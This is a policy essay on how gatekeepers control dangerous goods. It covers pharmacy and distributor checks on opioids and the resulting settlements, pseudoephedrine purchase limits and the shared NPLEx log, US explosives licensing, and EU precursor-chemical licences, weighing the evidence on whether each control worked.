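A pharmacy could once hide heavy buying of controlled drugs by splitting its orders among several suppliers, so that each saw only modest orders. The DEA has tracked sales of these drugs for years, and in 2019 it began letting a distributor see how many others had supplied a prospective customer in the previous six months, and how much each had sold. The figures show the buying pattern without naming the other suppliers, which protects commercial secrets. In October 2019, two decades into the opioid crisis, the agency also opened a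 central database for reports of suspicious orders, according to the DEA's *Suspicious Orders Report System (SORS)*.

### How the checks failed

Pharmacies often had the evidence they needed to refuse. Walmart's pharmacists sent its compliance team thousands of forms recording prescriptions they had refused. Many of these prescriptions came from doctors who appeared to be running "pill mills", practices that sell prescriptions without medical need. The DEA's *Walmart Agrees to Pay $50 Million for Illegally Filling Unlawful Opioid Prescriptions* (2026) describes the government's allegation that the team knew about these doctors and let the company keep filling their prescriptions. One compliance director wrote in an email that driving sales was a far better use of managers' time than analysing the forms.

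In the Justice Department's *Walgreens agrees to pay up to $350M*, the government accused the chain of refusing to share its prescriber data with its pharmacists, stopping them from warning each other about problem doctors, and pressing them to work too fast to check prescriptions. In a similar case against CVS, the government alleged that pharmacists rushed through prescriptions because of thin staffing and pay tied to performance targets, according to the Associated Press' *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case* (2026).

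All three companies settled, so no court decided whether these allegations were true, and CVS and Walmart admitted no wrongdoing. But the cases have much in common. The law places the duty to refuse on the individual pharmacist, while her employer decides how many minutes she has for each prescription and what she can see on her screen. Speed targets don't leave her time to call a doctor's office.

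Albertsons, a grocery chain that owns Safeway, did go to trial. OPB's *Albertsons must pay $900M for role in Washington opioid crisis, judge rules* (2026) describes Washington state's case, which included a customer in Kent who received more than 5,000 opioid pills in one month, or over 160 a day. The state also alleged that the company had sometimes forbidden pharmacists to refuse prescriptions from pill-mill doctors.

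Washington counted more than 6.5 million prescriptions that Albertsons had filled without documenting that a pharmacist had confirmed their medical purpose. A missing note doesn't make a prescription bad, and many of those patients were surely in pain, but without the notes nobody could later tell which prescriptions had been checked. Albertsons' vice president of pharmacy compliance testified that the company had also failed to report unusual orders to the DEA despite explicit instructions, according to Law360's *Albertsons Didn't Flag Suspicious Opioid Orders, Judge Hears*.

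Some of the diversion was ordinary theft. A Safeway employee in North Bend, Washington, reportedly took more than 70,000 opioid pills over two years. Pharmacies have to report such losses within one business day of discovering them, but the store notified the DEA months late.

### The lawsuits and what they cost

Thousands of state and local governments sued opioid manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies, mostly arguing that the companies had created a "public nuisance" (an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares). Most of these claims ended in national settlements, including a deal with the largest distributors (Carrier Management, 2025) and deals with the three biggest pharmacy chains (Fortune, 2022). The federal government brought its own cases under drug law. The Associated Press put the total for settlements over the past decade, including those with manufacturers,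 at more than $50 billion, most of it meant for dealing with the crisis.

| Defendant | Claimant | Sum | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three largest distributors | States and local governments | $21 billion | National settlement |
| Three largest distributors | Cabell County and Huntington, West Virginia | $2.5 billion sought | Judge ruled for the distributors on 19 November |
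| CVS and Walgreens | States and local governments | About $5 billion each | National settlements announced in 2022 |
| Walmart | States and local governments | $3.1 billion | National settlement announced in 2022 |
| Walgreens | Federal government | $300 million, plus $50 million if sold before fiscal 2032 | Settled in April 2025 |
| Walmart | Federal government | $50 million | Settled in August 2026 |
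| CVS | Federal government | $315 million | Settled in October 2026 |
| Albertsons | Numerous other claimants | $774 million | Settlement agreed in April 2026 |
| Albertsons | Washington state | $900 million | Verdict of 5 November, open to appeal |

The West Virginia case shows how hard it is to hold one gatekeeper responsible when there are several. By the plaintiffs' account, the three distributors shipped 81 million pills to Cabell County in eight years, roughly 100 pills a year for every resident. Judge David Faber ruled for the distributors in 2022, finding that they had substantially complied with their duties. In October 2025 an appeals court threw out that ruling because he had understood the duties too narrowly. Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2025) reports that the court told him to consider how often the distributors had raised their "thresholds", the limits above which their systems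 flag a customer's order. Raising a threshold lets larger orders through without being flagged.

Faber ruled for the distributors again in November 2026, finding that the plaintiffs had essentially relied on volume alone to show that the distributors had behaved unreasonably (Beck, 2026, *Cabell lawyers didn’t prove opioid flood was a ‘public nuisance,’ judge rules*). Volume is weak evidence if licensed doctors wrote most of the prescriptions in good faith, but much stronger if a distributor saw orders jump and raised the limit instead of asking why.

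Albertsons also blamed the doctors. Midway through the trial, Judge Janet Helson said she was still sceptical that the company's conduct had caused the overdose crisis, according to Law360's *'So What?': Albertsons Judge Skeptical Of Wash. Opioid Suit*. But she ruled for the state, finding that the chain had regularly failed to follow its own policies for checking prescriptions. The two cases applied different states' laws, which may account for much of the difference in outcome. A pharmacy is also easier to blame than a distributor, because it handles each prescription and can see who wrote it.

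It isn't clear that these sums deter anyone. Retail Insight Network reported that Walmart described the amount it had set aside as "immaterial", and the company currently makes $50 million in sales about every 35 minutes. The Justice Department's *CVS Agrees to Pay $315M for Illegally Filling Unlawful Opioid Prescriptions* (2026) covers alleged conduct up to December 2025, three years after CVS announced its national settlement of about $5 billion.

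The conditions attached to the settlements may matter more. Walgreens must check for seven years that it has enough staff for pharmacists to meet their legal duties, and must block prescriptions from doctors it learns are writing illegitimate ones. Walmart must monitor its dispensing patterns and run a hotline for reporting suspected illegal dispensing. These terms address the allegations quite directly, though it is too early to know whether they work.

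### Do monitoring programmes work?

Only a small fraction of providers enrolled in the databases and checked patients' histories while use was voluntary, according to *Prescription drug monitoring programs use mandates and prescription stimulant and depressant quantities*. Early studies found little effect, as such low use would suggest. One study reviewed in *Evaluating the impact of prescription drug monitoring program implementation* compared death rates from 1999 to 2005 in states with and without a programme and found no significant difference.

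Randomised evidence is scarce. *Responsible Prescribing of Opioids for Chronic Non-Cancer Pain*, a review, found a single controlled trial, covering 754 patients who had filled opioid prescriptions from at least three prescribers at three pharmacies within three months. The researchers sent the claims data and a letter on safer prescribing to the prescribers of some patients, and left the rest to usual care. Over a year, the patients whose prescribers were sent the data had greater reductions than the others in the number of prescribers (24 per cent), pharmacies (16 per cent) and opioid prescriptions (15 per cent). The trial didn't measure overdoses. It also sent the information directly to doctors, who would have to look it up themselves in a database.

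Many states now require doctors to check the state's prescription monitoring programme. The economists Thomas Buchmueller and Colleen Carey compared Medicare patients across states in a 2018 study and found that programmes without such a mandate had no effect on signs of misuse. Mandates cut the share of patients using five or more prescribers by about 8 per cent, and the share using five or more pharmacies by about 15 per cent. The effect was stronger where doctors had to check broadly than where they had to check only when already suspicious, which makes sense because patients who are skilled at doctor shopping don't arouse suspicion.

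The effect on deaths is harder to interpret. *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* associated mandatory programmes with about 519 fewer deaths from natural opioids, which include morphine, per 300 million people, and about 123 fewer from methadone. But it also associated laws widening access to naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, with about 1,344 more overdose deaths. Naloxone may have encouraged riskier drug use, as some economists have argued, but a simpler explanation is that states passed these laws when deaths were already climbing. If so, the same problem could distort the estimates for monitoring, in either direction.

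### The move to heroin and fentanyl

Displacement is a much bigger problem with opioids than with most ordinary crime, because dependent users feel ill without the drug and can easily find illegal dealers in many towns.

The clearest evidence comes from OxyContin, a widely misused brand of oxycodone, which its maker replaced in August 2010 with a version that was harder to abuse. In a 2019 paper, William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power found that heroin deaths began rising the month after the change, and rose faster where heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to get. They estimated that for each prescription opioid death the new version prevented, there was one more death from heroin.

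This was not a test of monitoring, because a new tablet affected every misuser of the brand at once, while a database mainly stops people who go to several doctors. Monitoring may still have the same effect, since *Systematic Evaluation* associated laws giving providers access to the databases with about 380 more deaths from synthetic opioids per 300 million people. But fentanyl, the main synthetic opioid, was spreading through the illegal market during those years for other reasons, so the laws may have caused few of those deaths.

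The displacement was harmful because illegal drugs vary so much in strength, whereas a person who misuses pharmacy tablets knows the dose. Still, tighter controls might have prevented many people from becoming dependent, and most of that benefit won't show up in a study of the months after a restriction. The harm came largely from restricting supply after many people had come to rely on it, often without offering them treatment.

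### Patients whom the gate keeps out

Nobody appears to have counted how many valid prescriptions American pharmacists refuse. A wrongly filled prescription may come up in a lawsuit years later, but a patient who is wrongly refused goes home in pain and leaves little record. The incentives also favor refusal, because a pharmacist can lose her career for filling a bad prescription but usually faces only an unpleasant conversation for turning away an honest patient.

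The evidence about doctors is better. In a 2019 study, Pooja Lagisetty and colleagues had callers pose as patients taking long-term opioids and telephone 194 primary care clinics in Michigan. About 40 per cent of the clinics said they would not prescribe opioids. Some may have had good medical reasons, but they could hardly have known from a telephone call whether the patient needed the drug.

Cutting off an existing patient can be dangerous. Alicia Agnoli and colleagues (2021) followed more than 113,000 American patients on stable, high doses of opioids. Those whose doctors reduced the dose had 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal episodes per 100 person-years, compared with 5.5 among the others. Doctors may have reduced doses for patients who were already in trouble, and the researchers could adjust only for what was in the records. Even so, the result is a serious warning against assuming that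 refusal is the safe choice.

Doctors and pharmacists have also clashed over the checks. A pharmacist's call to confirm a prescription takes a doctor away from patients, and some doctors hear it as an accusation. The American Medical Association describes meetings in 2013 and 2014 that produced a consensus document on red flags and the pressures each side faces. The document probably helps with the easy cases, but it does less for a patient whose pharmacy now refuses her doctor's prescriptions, since she may be a genuine patient and still need to find another prescriber quickly.

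### Pharmacy online

The old arrangement relied on patient, doctor and pharmacist being in roughly the same place, but the internet let people obtain prescriptions and drugs from a distance. Ryan Haight, an 18-year-old Californian, died in 2001 after taking hydrocodone he had ordered online, prescribed by a doctor he had never met. In 2008 Congress passed the Ryan Haight Act, which generally requires practitioners to examine a patient in person at least once before prescribing a controlled drug over the internet. It also requires online pharmacies that dispense these drugs to obtain a special DEA registration.

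Many sellers still ignore the law altogether. The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy, which represents state regulators, has reviewed thousands of websites selling prescription drugs and found that about 95 per cent break the law or fall short of the association's safety standards. This is a share of sites, not sales, and illegal sellers can open dozens of sites under different names. A reviewer looking for offenders will also find more of them than a random sample would. Even so, a customer who wants drugs without a prescription can easily find an illegal seller.

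A pharmacist can refuse a customer at the counter but cannot stop a website abroad from selling to them. The companies that carry the website's advertisements, process its payments or deliver its parcels can make such sales harder. In 2011 Google forfeited $500 million to the US government for carrying advertisements from Canadian pharmacies that shipped drugs illegally to Americans. In a study published the same year, Kirill Levchenko and colleagues bought goods advertised in spam email, including medicines, traced the payments and found that a handful of banks handled 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods they studied. Closing a merchant account may therefore do more damage than closing a website, although sellers can look for another bank or switch to cryptocurrency.

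Telehealth companies pose a different problem, since their doctors and nurses hold real licences. The government waived the in-person examination in March 2020 because of the pandemic and then kept extending the waiver. The fourth extension runs to the end of 2026. The waiver let many patients get treatment they might otherwise have missed, especially in places with few specialists. It also let a company prescribe controlled drugs to patients across the country after a short video call.

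Done Global, a telehealth company, sold subscriptions for attention deficit disorder treatment. In November 2025 a federal jury convicted its founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody, of conspiring to illegally distribute Adderall, a stimulant. Prosecutors said the company had kept first appointments under 30 minutes and discouraged follow-up visits. In 2024 another telehealth company, Cerebral, agreed to pay more than $3.6 million over business practices that, according to prosecutors, encouraged the unauthorised distribution of controlled drugs.

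The accusations resemble those against the pharmacy chains. The professionals had valid credentials, but the companies allegedly gave them too little time and freedom to refuse. A telehealth company can do this without opening shops, and can reach a national scale within a year or two.

Shutting down such a company also cuts off all its honest patients at once. After the arrests of He and Brody in June 2024, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned that 30,000 to 50,000 people might lose access to their treatment, and that some might turn to illegal sellers whose pills could contain fentanyl.

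## Pseudoephedrine: purchase limits and shared sales records

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant found in cold and allergy medicines such as Sudafed. It is also a precursor, a chemical with ordinary uses that someone can also use to make a drug or an explosive. Illegal laboratories in the United States have used it to make methamphetamine, a powerful and addictive stimulant.

In most of the country, any adult who shows identification can buy pseudoephedrine without a prescription. The main controls are a quantity limit and a sales log, so the case gives a good idea of what those two can do when no doctor or licensing body vouches for the buyer. Sales restrictions seem to have closed many small laboratories, at least for a few years, but there is little sign that they reduced methamphetamine use.

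### What the 2006 law requires

Police reported more than 24,000 methamphetamine lab incidents in 2004, including dump sites and seized equipment as well as working labs, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Drug Control* (2013). Oklahoma restricted retail sales of pseudoephedrine that year, and more than 30 other states had followed by November 2005. Congress then set national rules in the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which became law in March 2006.

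Under the Act, shops must keep pseudoephedrine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. The customer shows identification, writes her name, her address, and the date and time in a logbook, and signs it. The seller checks these details and records the product and the amount. A customer may buy up to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days.

The monthly limit is fairly generous for one person. DEA's *Preventing the Retail Diversion of Pseudoephedrine*, a leaflet for shops, converts it to 183 tablets of a common strength. News Wire's *Pseudoephedrine could go back on open pharmacy shelves* (2026) gives New Zealand's maximum adult dose as 240 milligrams a day, which is four of those tablets, or 120 over 30 days. Someone buying for two badly congested adults could still reach the limit.

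The leaflet describes the daily limit as applying to what a shop sells and the monthly limit as applying to what a person buys. This division made sense when each shop kept its own logbook, because a pharmacist couldn't know what a customer had bought at other shops.

### One buyer, four pharmacies

Suppose a man tries to buy 3.6 grams at a different pharmacy on each of four days.

| Day | Pharmacy | With separate logbooks | With a shared log |
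|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A | Sale goes through, total 3.6 g | Sale goes through, total 3.6 g |
| Tuesday | B | Sale goes through, total 7.2 g | Sale goes through, total 7.2 g |
| Wednesday | C | Sale goes through, total 10.8 g | Blocked, since the total would pass 9 g |
| Thursday | D | Sale goes through, total 14.4 g | Blocked again |

If pharmacies keep separate logbooks, a buyer can collect 14.4 grams of pseudoephedrine from four of them in a week, well over the limit, while each pharmacy records one lawful sale. A police officer could prove the offence by visiting all four and comparing their logbooks, but she would need a reason to look, and by then the buyer would have the tablets.

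Most states now use a shared log called the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx). Mississippi Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 2119* (2021) requires the pharmacy to submit the customer's identification details and the amount before completing a sale. If the purchase would exceed the limit, the system returns a stop-sale alert and the pharmacy must not complete the sale. A clerk who reasonably fears imminent bodily harm can override the alert, and the system records the override.

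The log links the participating states, so a buyer's total carries over from one to another. In 2011, when 11 states were taking part, GAO counted about 15.5 million purchases and 435,000 blocked sales, so the system stopped roughly 2.7 per cent of attempts. That rate is a poor measure of how much diversion the system prevented, because some of the people it stopped were presumably allergy sufferers who had lost track of their purchases, and a determined buyer could send someone else.

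Blocking sales also makes investigations harder. Indiana and Tennessee had previously used systems that let excessive sales go through and gave police leads. Officers there told GAO that exceeding the limit was an offence, which could justify a search warrant. Once NPLEx stopped buyers from exceeding the limit, suspects were harder to identify.

Still, a log can help police who already have a suspect. A Tennessee task force set an alert on a man it had linked to methamphetamine, was notified the next time he bought pseudoephedrine, and found that he had sold it to a producer in Mississippi. Other officers use the records after an arrest to estimate how much pseudoephedrine a suspect has diverted or to identify shops that may have video of him.

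### When each buyer stays under the limit

Suppose four people each buy 3.6 grams and hand it to the same man. He again has 14.4 grams, but this time the shared log blocks none of the sales, because it adds up purchases by identity document and each buyer is far below the monthly limit. Police call this "smurfing". AI developers face a similar problem when someone spreads misuse across many accounts.

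A lower limit would force the organiser to recruit more people, but it would also turn away more patients. Recruits don't seem to have been hard to find. GAO reported that a box costing $7 or less could resell for $30 to $100, and that the buyers included students, elderly people and homeless people. Most of these buyers had no professional standing to lose, whereas a locksmith who misuses the key-code registry may lose her livelihood.

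False identification makes the problem worse. In 2012 Tennessee police found a ring of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false documents over nine months. The tracking system had blocked one of their purchases. False names also make the log less useful in court, and an advisory board on methamphetamine enforcement said prosecutors had come to prefer eyewitness accounts. Investigators then have to watch suspects in person, expensive work that the log is supposed to make unnecessary.

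### Did the restrictions close laboratories?

The best evidence on the early retail limits comes from *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013), a working paper that the *Journal of Public Economics* published the following year. Because 35 states introduced restrictions at different times between 2004 and 2006, the economists could compare monthly figures before and after each state's law, using the other states to account for nationwide trends.

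The researchers estimated that the laws reduced the number of labs by 36 per cent and domestic production capacity by about 25 per cent. Capacity fell less because the effect was clearest among small and medium-sized labs. The estimated fall for the largest labs, 22 per cent, wasn't statistically significant. The researchers could count only the labs that police discovered, so if logbooks helped police find a larger share of labs, the true reduction was larger.

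States usually adopted limits, identity checks and secure storage together, and only 24 of them required a logbook, so this was not a test of logging alone. Shared electronic logs were still rare, so much of the benefit came without them. Stopping people from buying large amounts at once or stealing from open shelves may have been enough.

The improvement did not last everywhere. National incidents fell to about 7,000 in 2007, then rose above 15,000 in 2010. Officials blamed group buying and a new way of producing small batches. We can use GAO's figures to compare states that tracked sales electronically with Oregon and Mississippi, which required a prescription.

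| State | Main rule | Incidents in 2004 | 2007 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Electronic tracking from June 2008 | 622 | 310 | 1,359 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | Electronic tracking from 2006 | 914 | 114 | 880 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | Electronic tracking from 2006 | 2,369 | 603 | 2,153 | 2,326 |
| Oregon | Prescription from July 2006 | 632 | 43 | 21 | 11 |
| Mississippi | Prescription from July 2010 | 561 | 182 | 937 | 321 |
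| Washington | Electronic tracking only from October 2011 | 962 | 240 | 46 | 33 |

Tracking might have slowed the rise in Kentucky, Oklahoma and Tennessee, but it did not stop it. States with a growing problem also had more reason to adopt tracking. Tennessee is a poor test of real-time blocking because it didn't join NPLEx until January 2012.

Other factors may explain part of the prescription rule's apparently much better results. Oregon's incidents had already fallen by 63 per cent in 2005, before the rule began, and neighbouring Washington saw a steep decline without one. Three of Mississippi's four neighbours also recorded falls of more than half between 2009 and 2011. Part of those falls may reflect reduced reporting, since federal money for cleaning up labs ran out for most of 2011 and police had less incentive to report the labs they found.

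GAO used a statistical model to try to isolate the effect of the prescription rule. After adjusting for factors such as region and policing, it found that Oregon's rate of lab incidents fell by over 90 per cent. Two studies from 2012 had reached the opposite conclusion, which GAO attributed to differences in methods and data. The rule probably helped, but the 90 per cent estimate is not very reliable.

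Some buyers went to neighbouring states for pseudoephedrine. In less than 11 months, people with Oregon identification made over 30,000 purchases in neighbouring states. People with Mississippi identification made over 172,000, counted from the dates Mississippi's neighbours joined the shared log. Many of these buyers probably had colds, but police in both states traced pseudoephedrine from labs to shops across the state line.

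Arkansas responded in 2011 by banning non-prescription sales to most people without Arkansas identification. It also told pharmacists to decide whether each buyer without a prescription had a legitimate medical need, which added a check on purpose to the purchase limits and sales records. Some retailers, including Walmart, chose to require a prescription instead.

The prescription rule inconvenienced patients. Recorded pseudoephedrine sales and prescriptions in Mississippi, excluding Walmart's over-the-counter sales, fell from about 749,000 units in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011. Those totals don't show how much of the drop came from drug producers and how much from people who left their congestion untreated or bought a weaker remedy.

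### Where the methamphetamine came from instead

Closing labs had little visible effect on drug use. Dobkin and colleagues found no rise in the price of methamphetamine after the state laws and no fall in its purity. Neither positive drug tests among workers and hospital patients nor drug arrests changed significantly. The workplace results make a change of more than about 10 per cent in the rate of positive tests unlikely. But a test shows only whether someone has used the drug recently, so these data could have missed regular users who were taking somewhat less.

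The most likely explanation is that producers elsewhere, mainly in Mexico, replaced the lost supply. The DEA estimated that smaller domestic labs supplied only 35 per cent of the methamphetamine Americans consumed in 2004, so closing about a third of them would have removed very roughly an eighth of the supply, even if nobody had replaced it. Seizures at the south-western border rose by 19 per cent between 2004 and 2006.

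*Drugs and Crime in the US* (D'Este, 2015), a preliminary paper, found a similar 37 per cent fall in labs, along with a fall of 8 to 16 per cent in property and violent crime. The drop in crime is hard to explain if drug use did not change, unless the labs themselves were attracting crime.

An earlier intervention shows that precursor controls can reduce use. In mid-1995 the federal government disrupted the supply of precursors to methamphetamine producers. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) reports that the price of the drug tripled and its purity fell from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved, admissions for treatment fell by 35 per cent, and use among people under arrest fell by 55 per cent. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial drop in property or violent crime.

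The effect soon faded, with prices recovering in about four months and the health measures in about 18 months, according to Pollack in *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*. In a passage reproduced in *It's hard to change a market*, the economists attributed the success to producers' dependence on a small number of suppliers. Retail limits apply at the other end of the supply chain, to thousands of shops and millions of customers, and hardly affect a foreign producer who buys chemicals in bulk.

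Governments are still trying to control the bulk trade. China now requires permits to export 18 drug-making chemicals to the United States, Mexico and Canada, according to Associated Press' *China expands export control on drug precursors ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). If the 1995 case is a guide, such controls will have the most effect where producers have few other suppliers.

Moving production abroad did benefit American towns. Labs catch fire and leave toxic waste, and GAO found reports of more than 21,000 children affected by them between 2002 and 2011. Over five years, Tennessee alone spent about $70 million on foster care for children it had removed from homes with labs. But a count of American labs leaves out any harm around the Mexican ones.

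### Why Oregon and Mississippi dropped the prescription rule

Both states returned to non-prescription sales on 1 January 2022. In Oregon the bill passed the House by 54 votes to 4. Wong, in *Legislation passes Oregon House to loosen restrictions on purchasing some cold medications*, quotes the bill's floor manager, Bill Post, as saying that the old rule had worked and that labs had gone down "to almost nothing". But by then most production had moved to Mexico, and patients still had to see a doctor to get pseudoephedrine.

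The Commercial Dispatch (2022) interviewed Eddie Hawkins, a Mississippi sheriff who had helped draft the state's prescription rule and opposed its repeal. Hawkins said the rule was meant to solve "the meth lab problem", not the meth problem, and thought that use of the drug was probably higher than ever. He didn't expect labs to return in their old numbers, because the imported drug was more potent. But he worried that even a few would be hard to handle, since his office no longer had anyone trained to deal with them.

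The two states now rely on electronic tracking. Mississippi's bill set a monthly limit of 7.2 grams, below the federal limit of 9 grams, and gave police real-time access to the log. Oregon kept the federal limit, and its police need a subpoena to get information from the log (Droppers, 2021, *HB 2648 Staff Measure Summary*). The subpoena requirement protects buyers' privacy, but it also makes it harder for police to spot a group of buyers while they are still buying.

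## Explosives: licences for materials and laws on instructions

Governments restrict explosives much as they restrict controlled drugs, with licences, locked stores and records. They mostly treat instructions for making explosives differently. In the United States, quarry workers must undergo background checks before they handle blasting supplies, but a bookshop can usually sell a manual on explosives to anyone.

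This combination makes sense if instructions are of little use to someone who can't get the materials. It works less well for home-made explosives, because people make them from chemicals that also have ordinary uses. European law controls who may buy the most dangerous of these chemicals. US federal law controls them much less, and it also protects the publication of instructions far more than British law does.

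### Federal licences and permits

Congress created the federal licensing system in 1970, but for three decades people who bought explosives in their home state and used them there didn't need a federal permit. The Safe Explosives Act of November 2002 ended that exception. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, which runs the system, wrote the new rules. ATF (2003) required everyone who received explosives from 24 May 2003 onwards to hold a federal licence or permit. People who transport them need one too, according to ATF's *What changes were brought about by the Safe Explosives Act?*

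Manufacturers, importers and dealers need a licence, while users such as demolition firms need a permit. Both last three years. Someone who needs explosives only occasionally can apply for a limited permit, which lasts one year and allows up to six purchases within the holder's state.

A quarry company that applies must name its "responsible persons", the managers who control how it handles explosives, and send their fingerprints and photographs. For each employee who will handle explosives, it must send only a name and other identifying details. ATF checks both groups for legal bars, which include a serious criminal conviction or pending charge, illegal drug use, certain court findings about mental health, and a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces. The law also bars most foreign citizens who are not permanent residents.

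If an employee passes the background check, ATF issues a letter of clearance. If the employee fails, ATF must notify both the employee and the company, and explain how to appeal.

The company has to show that it can store explosives safely, but not that it needs them. ATF can inspect the store without a warrant and generally visits at least once every three years. Sellers keep records of each transaction for five years, and the quarry keeps a running tally of the explosives in each store, so a stocktake can expose theft even by an employee who passed the background check. Anyone who discovers a theft must report it to ATF and the local police within 24 hours.

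ATF did not always carry out the background checks properly, at least in the early years. In 2005 the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, in *Review of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives' Implementation of the Safe Explosives Act*, compared a sample of 683 employees in ATF's database with FBI records. At least 59 of them, or 9 per cent, had never had the required FBI check. ATF had nevertheless cleared 25 of the 59 to handle explosives, and their employers presumably could not tell that the check was missing. The other 34 were still waiting for a decision. ATF may well have fixed the problem in the more than 20 years since the review.

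Employers complain more about delay. The Institute of Makers of Explosives (IME), which represents the industry, says that checks can take up to six months. It wants workers to be able to keep their clearance when they change employers, and it wants quicker appeals for long-serving employees whom a renewal check flags. The first request seems sensible, since changing jobs doesn't make a worker more dangerous. ATF would still need to know where each cleared person was working so that it could tell the employer if it withdrew the clearance.

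### Europe's licences for precursors

A licence for finished explosives does little to stop someone who makes their own. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) therefore bars members of the public from buying, importing, possessing or using certain precursor chemicals above set concentrations. Weaker versions remain on sale because they work well enough for many household purposes.

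Each country can make exceptions by issuing licences, but most have chosen not to. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists a ban in 16 of the 27 member states and some form of licensing in eight, including Denmark, Ireland and the Netherlands. It cites national laws for Austria, Germany and Spain without indicating which approach they take.

Suppose a hobbyist in Sweden, which licenses four substances, wants one of them at a restricted strength. Under European Union rules, the authority considers whether she can show that she needs it, whether a weaker version or a different product would do, whether she has a criminal record anywhere in the Union, and how she plans to store the chemical. It must refuse if it has reasonable grounds to doubt her purpose. A licence lasts three years at most, and the authority may limit it to a single purchase.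 Each time she buys, the seller checks her identity and licence and writes the amount on the licence, so the next seller can see what she has bought even without a shared database like the one American pharmacies use for pseudoephedrine.

A business or tradesman doesn't need a licence, so the seller has to check what the chemical is for. She asks for identification, the customer's trade, the company's registration details and the intended use, then judges whether the use fits the trade. A farmer may have a good reason to buy a chemical that would be an odd purchase for an accountant. The seller can rely on the same answers for a year unless the customer's purchases change significantly. She keeps the information for 18 months.

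| | US explosives licence or permit | EU precursor licence, where a country offers one |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Explosives | Restricted chemicals above a set concentration |
| Who undergoes a check | Managers, and employees who handle explosives | The individual applicant |
| Proof of need | Not required | Required |
| Storage | ATF inspects | The authority considers the applicant's plan |
| Seller keeps records for | Five years | 18 months |
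| Deadline for reporting a theft | 24 hours | 24 hours, if the loss is significant |
| Longest period before renewal | Three years | Three years |

Sellers must also report a transaction within 24 hours of deciding that it is suspicious. This duty extends to a second group of chemicals, which anyone may buy without a licence. The Regulation lists the main warning signs, such as a customer who can't plausibly explain what the product is for or won't show identification. American pharmacists have long asked the DEA for a list like this. The Regulation's list is short and general, so a criminal would probably learn very little from it that he couldn't guess.

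The seller must report a suspicious sale but doesn't always have to refuse it. A pharmacist who knows that a prescription is bad must refuse to fill it. Letting the seller decide gives police a chance to watch a buyer who doesn't know he is suspected, but it may also leave him with the chemical.

Online marketplaces have lighter duties. They must tell sellers about the rules, help them comply, and run reasonable procedures for detecting and reporting suspicious transactions, but they don't have to check buyers' identities themselves. The European Union also ruled out any general duty to monitor, and a marketplace with reasonable procedures isn't liable under the Regulation for transactions it misses. These terms are fairly generous for companies that see far more transactions than any shop. Legislators may now want stricter ones, since draft rules on drug precursors would make marketplaces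 verify a seller's authorisation before publishing a listing, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026).

### Have the European rules worked?

The 2019 Regulation replaced one from 2013 that had let countries set up their own licensing and registration schemes. When the European Commission proposed the change in 2018, it reported that the amount of precursors on sale to the public had fallen. But the new Regulation acknowledges that the old controls had not adequately prevented criminals from obtaining precursors. Terrorists used home-made explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016, Manchester and London in 2017, and Lyon in 2019.

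Both findings can be true, because the few determined buyers are the hardest to stop. Nobody knows how many attacks the old rules prevented, because would-be bombers who give up after a shop refuses them rarely appear in any record.

The 2019 rules are even harder to judge. The Commission set up a monitoring programme for them in 2020, but its public page on the Regulation gives no totals for licences or suspicious-transaction reports. A rise in reports would be ambiguous anyway, because it could mean more suspicious customers or better-trained shop assistants. The Commission was evaluating the Regulation in 2025 and held a public consultation that spring. The European Commission's counter-terrorism agenda, *ProtectEU* (2026), still described the Regulation as under review in February 2026.

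The agenda also notes that terrorists have turned to cheap, simple methods such as knives and vehicles. The controls on chemicals could have caused some of that shift, though attackers may simply prefer methods that need no preparation. Simpler methods are not necessarily less deadly. A knife attack usually kills fewer people than a bomb, but the man who drove a lorry through a crowd in Nice in 2016 killed 86.

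### The lapsed US programme for chemical plants

US federal law has no equivalent of the European licence for household buyers. Its main programme against the misuse of dangerous chemicals applied to industrial sites and no longer exists.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2007. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, explains how they worked. About 45,000 sites made, used or stored hazardous chemicals, and the government designated some 3,200 of them as high-risk, mainly because of which chemicals they held and how much. Those sites had to meet 18 standards on matters such as fencing, access control and staff vetting, with an inspection every two years.

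The programme's legal authority expired in July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate before the summer break, according to Axios (2023). Kelly Murray, who ran chemical security at the DHS agency responsible, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), wrote that the country lacked such a regulatory programme for the first time in 15 years (Murray, in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*). Supporters have since tried to revive the programme, including through an amendment to the annual defence bill, the trade publisher 3E reported. Three years after the lapse, plant owners were still deciding for themselves how much security they needed.

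Companies can build their own fences, but they can't check their staff against the government's terrorist watchlist. When the programme ended, it was continuously vetting about 500,000 people. Over its lifetime it had found 13 who were on the list, or roughly one in 38,000. CISA spent about $500,000 a year on the vetting for about eight years, or around $300,000 per match, not counting what the companies spent.

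Nobody has measured what is needed to judge whether that is good value. Being on the watchlist doesn't prove that someone was planning an attack, but 13 matches may understate the benefit, because the check may have deterred some people from applying for jobs that required it. GAO thought the gap serious enough to recommend a voluntary vetting scheme. DHS rejected the recommendation, saying it no longer had the legal framework the old programme relied on.

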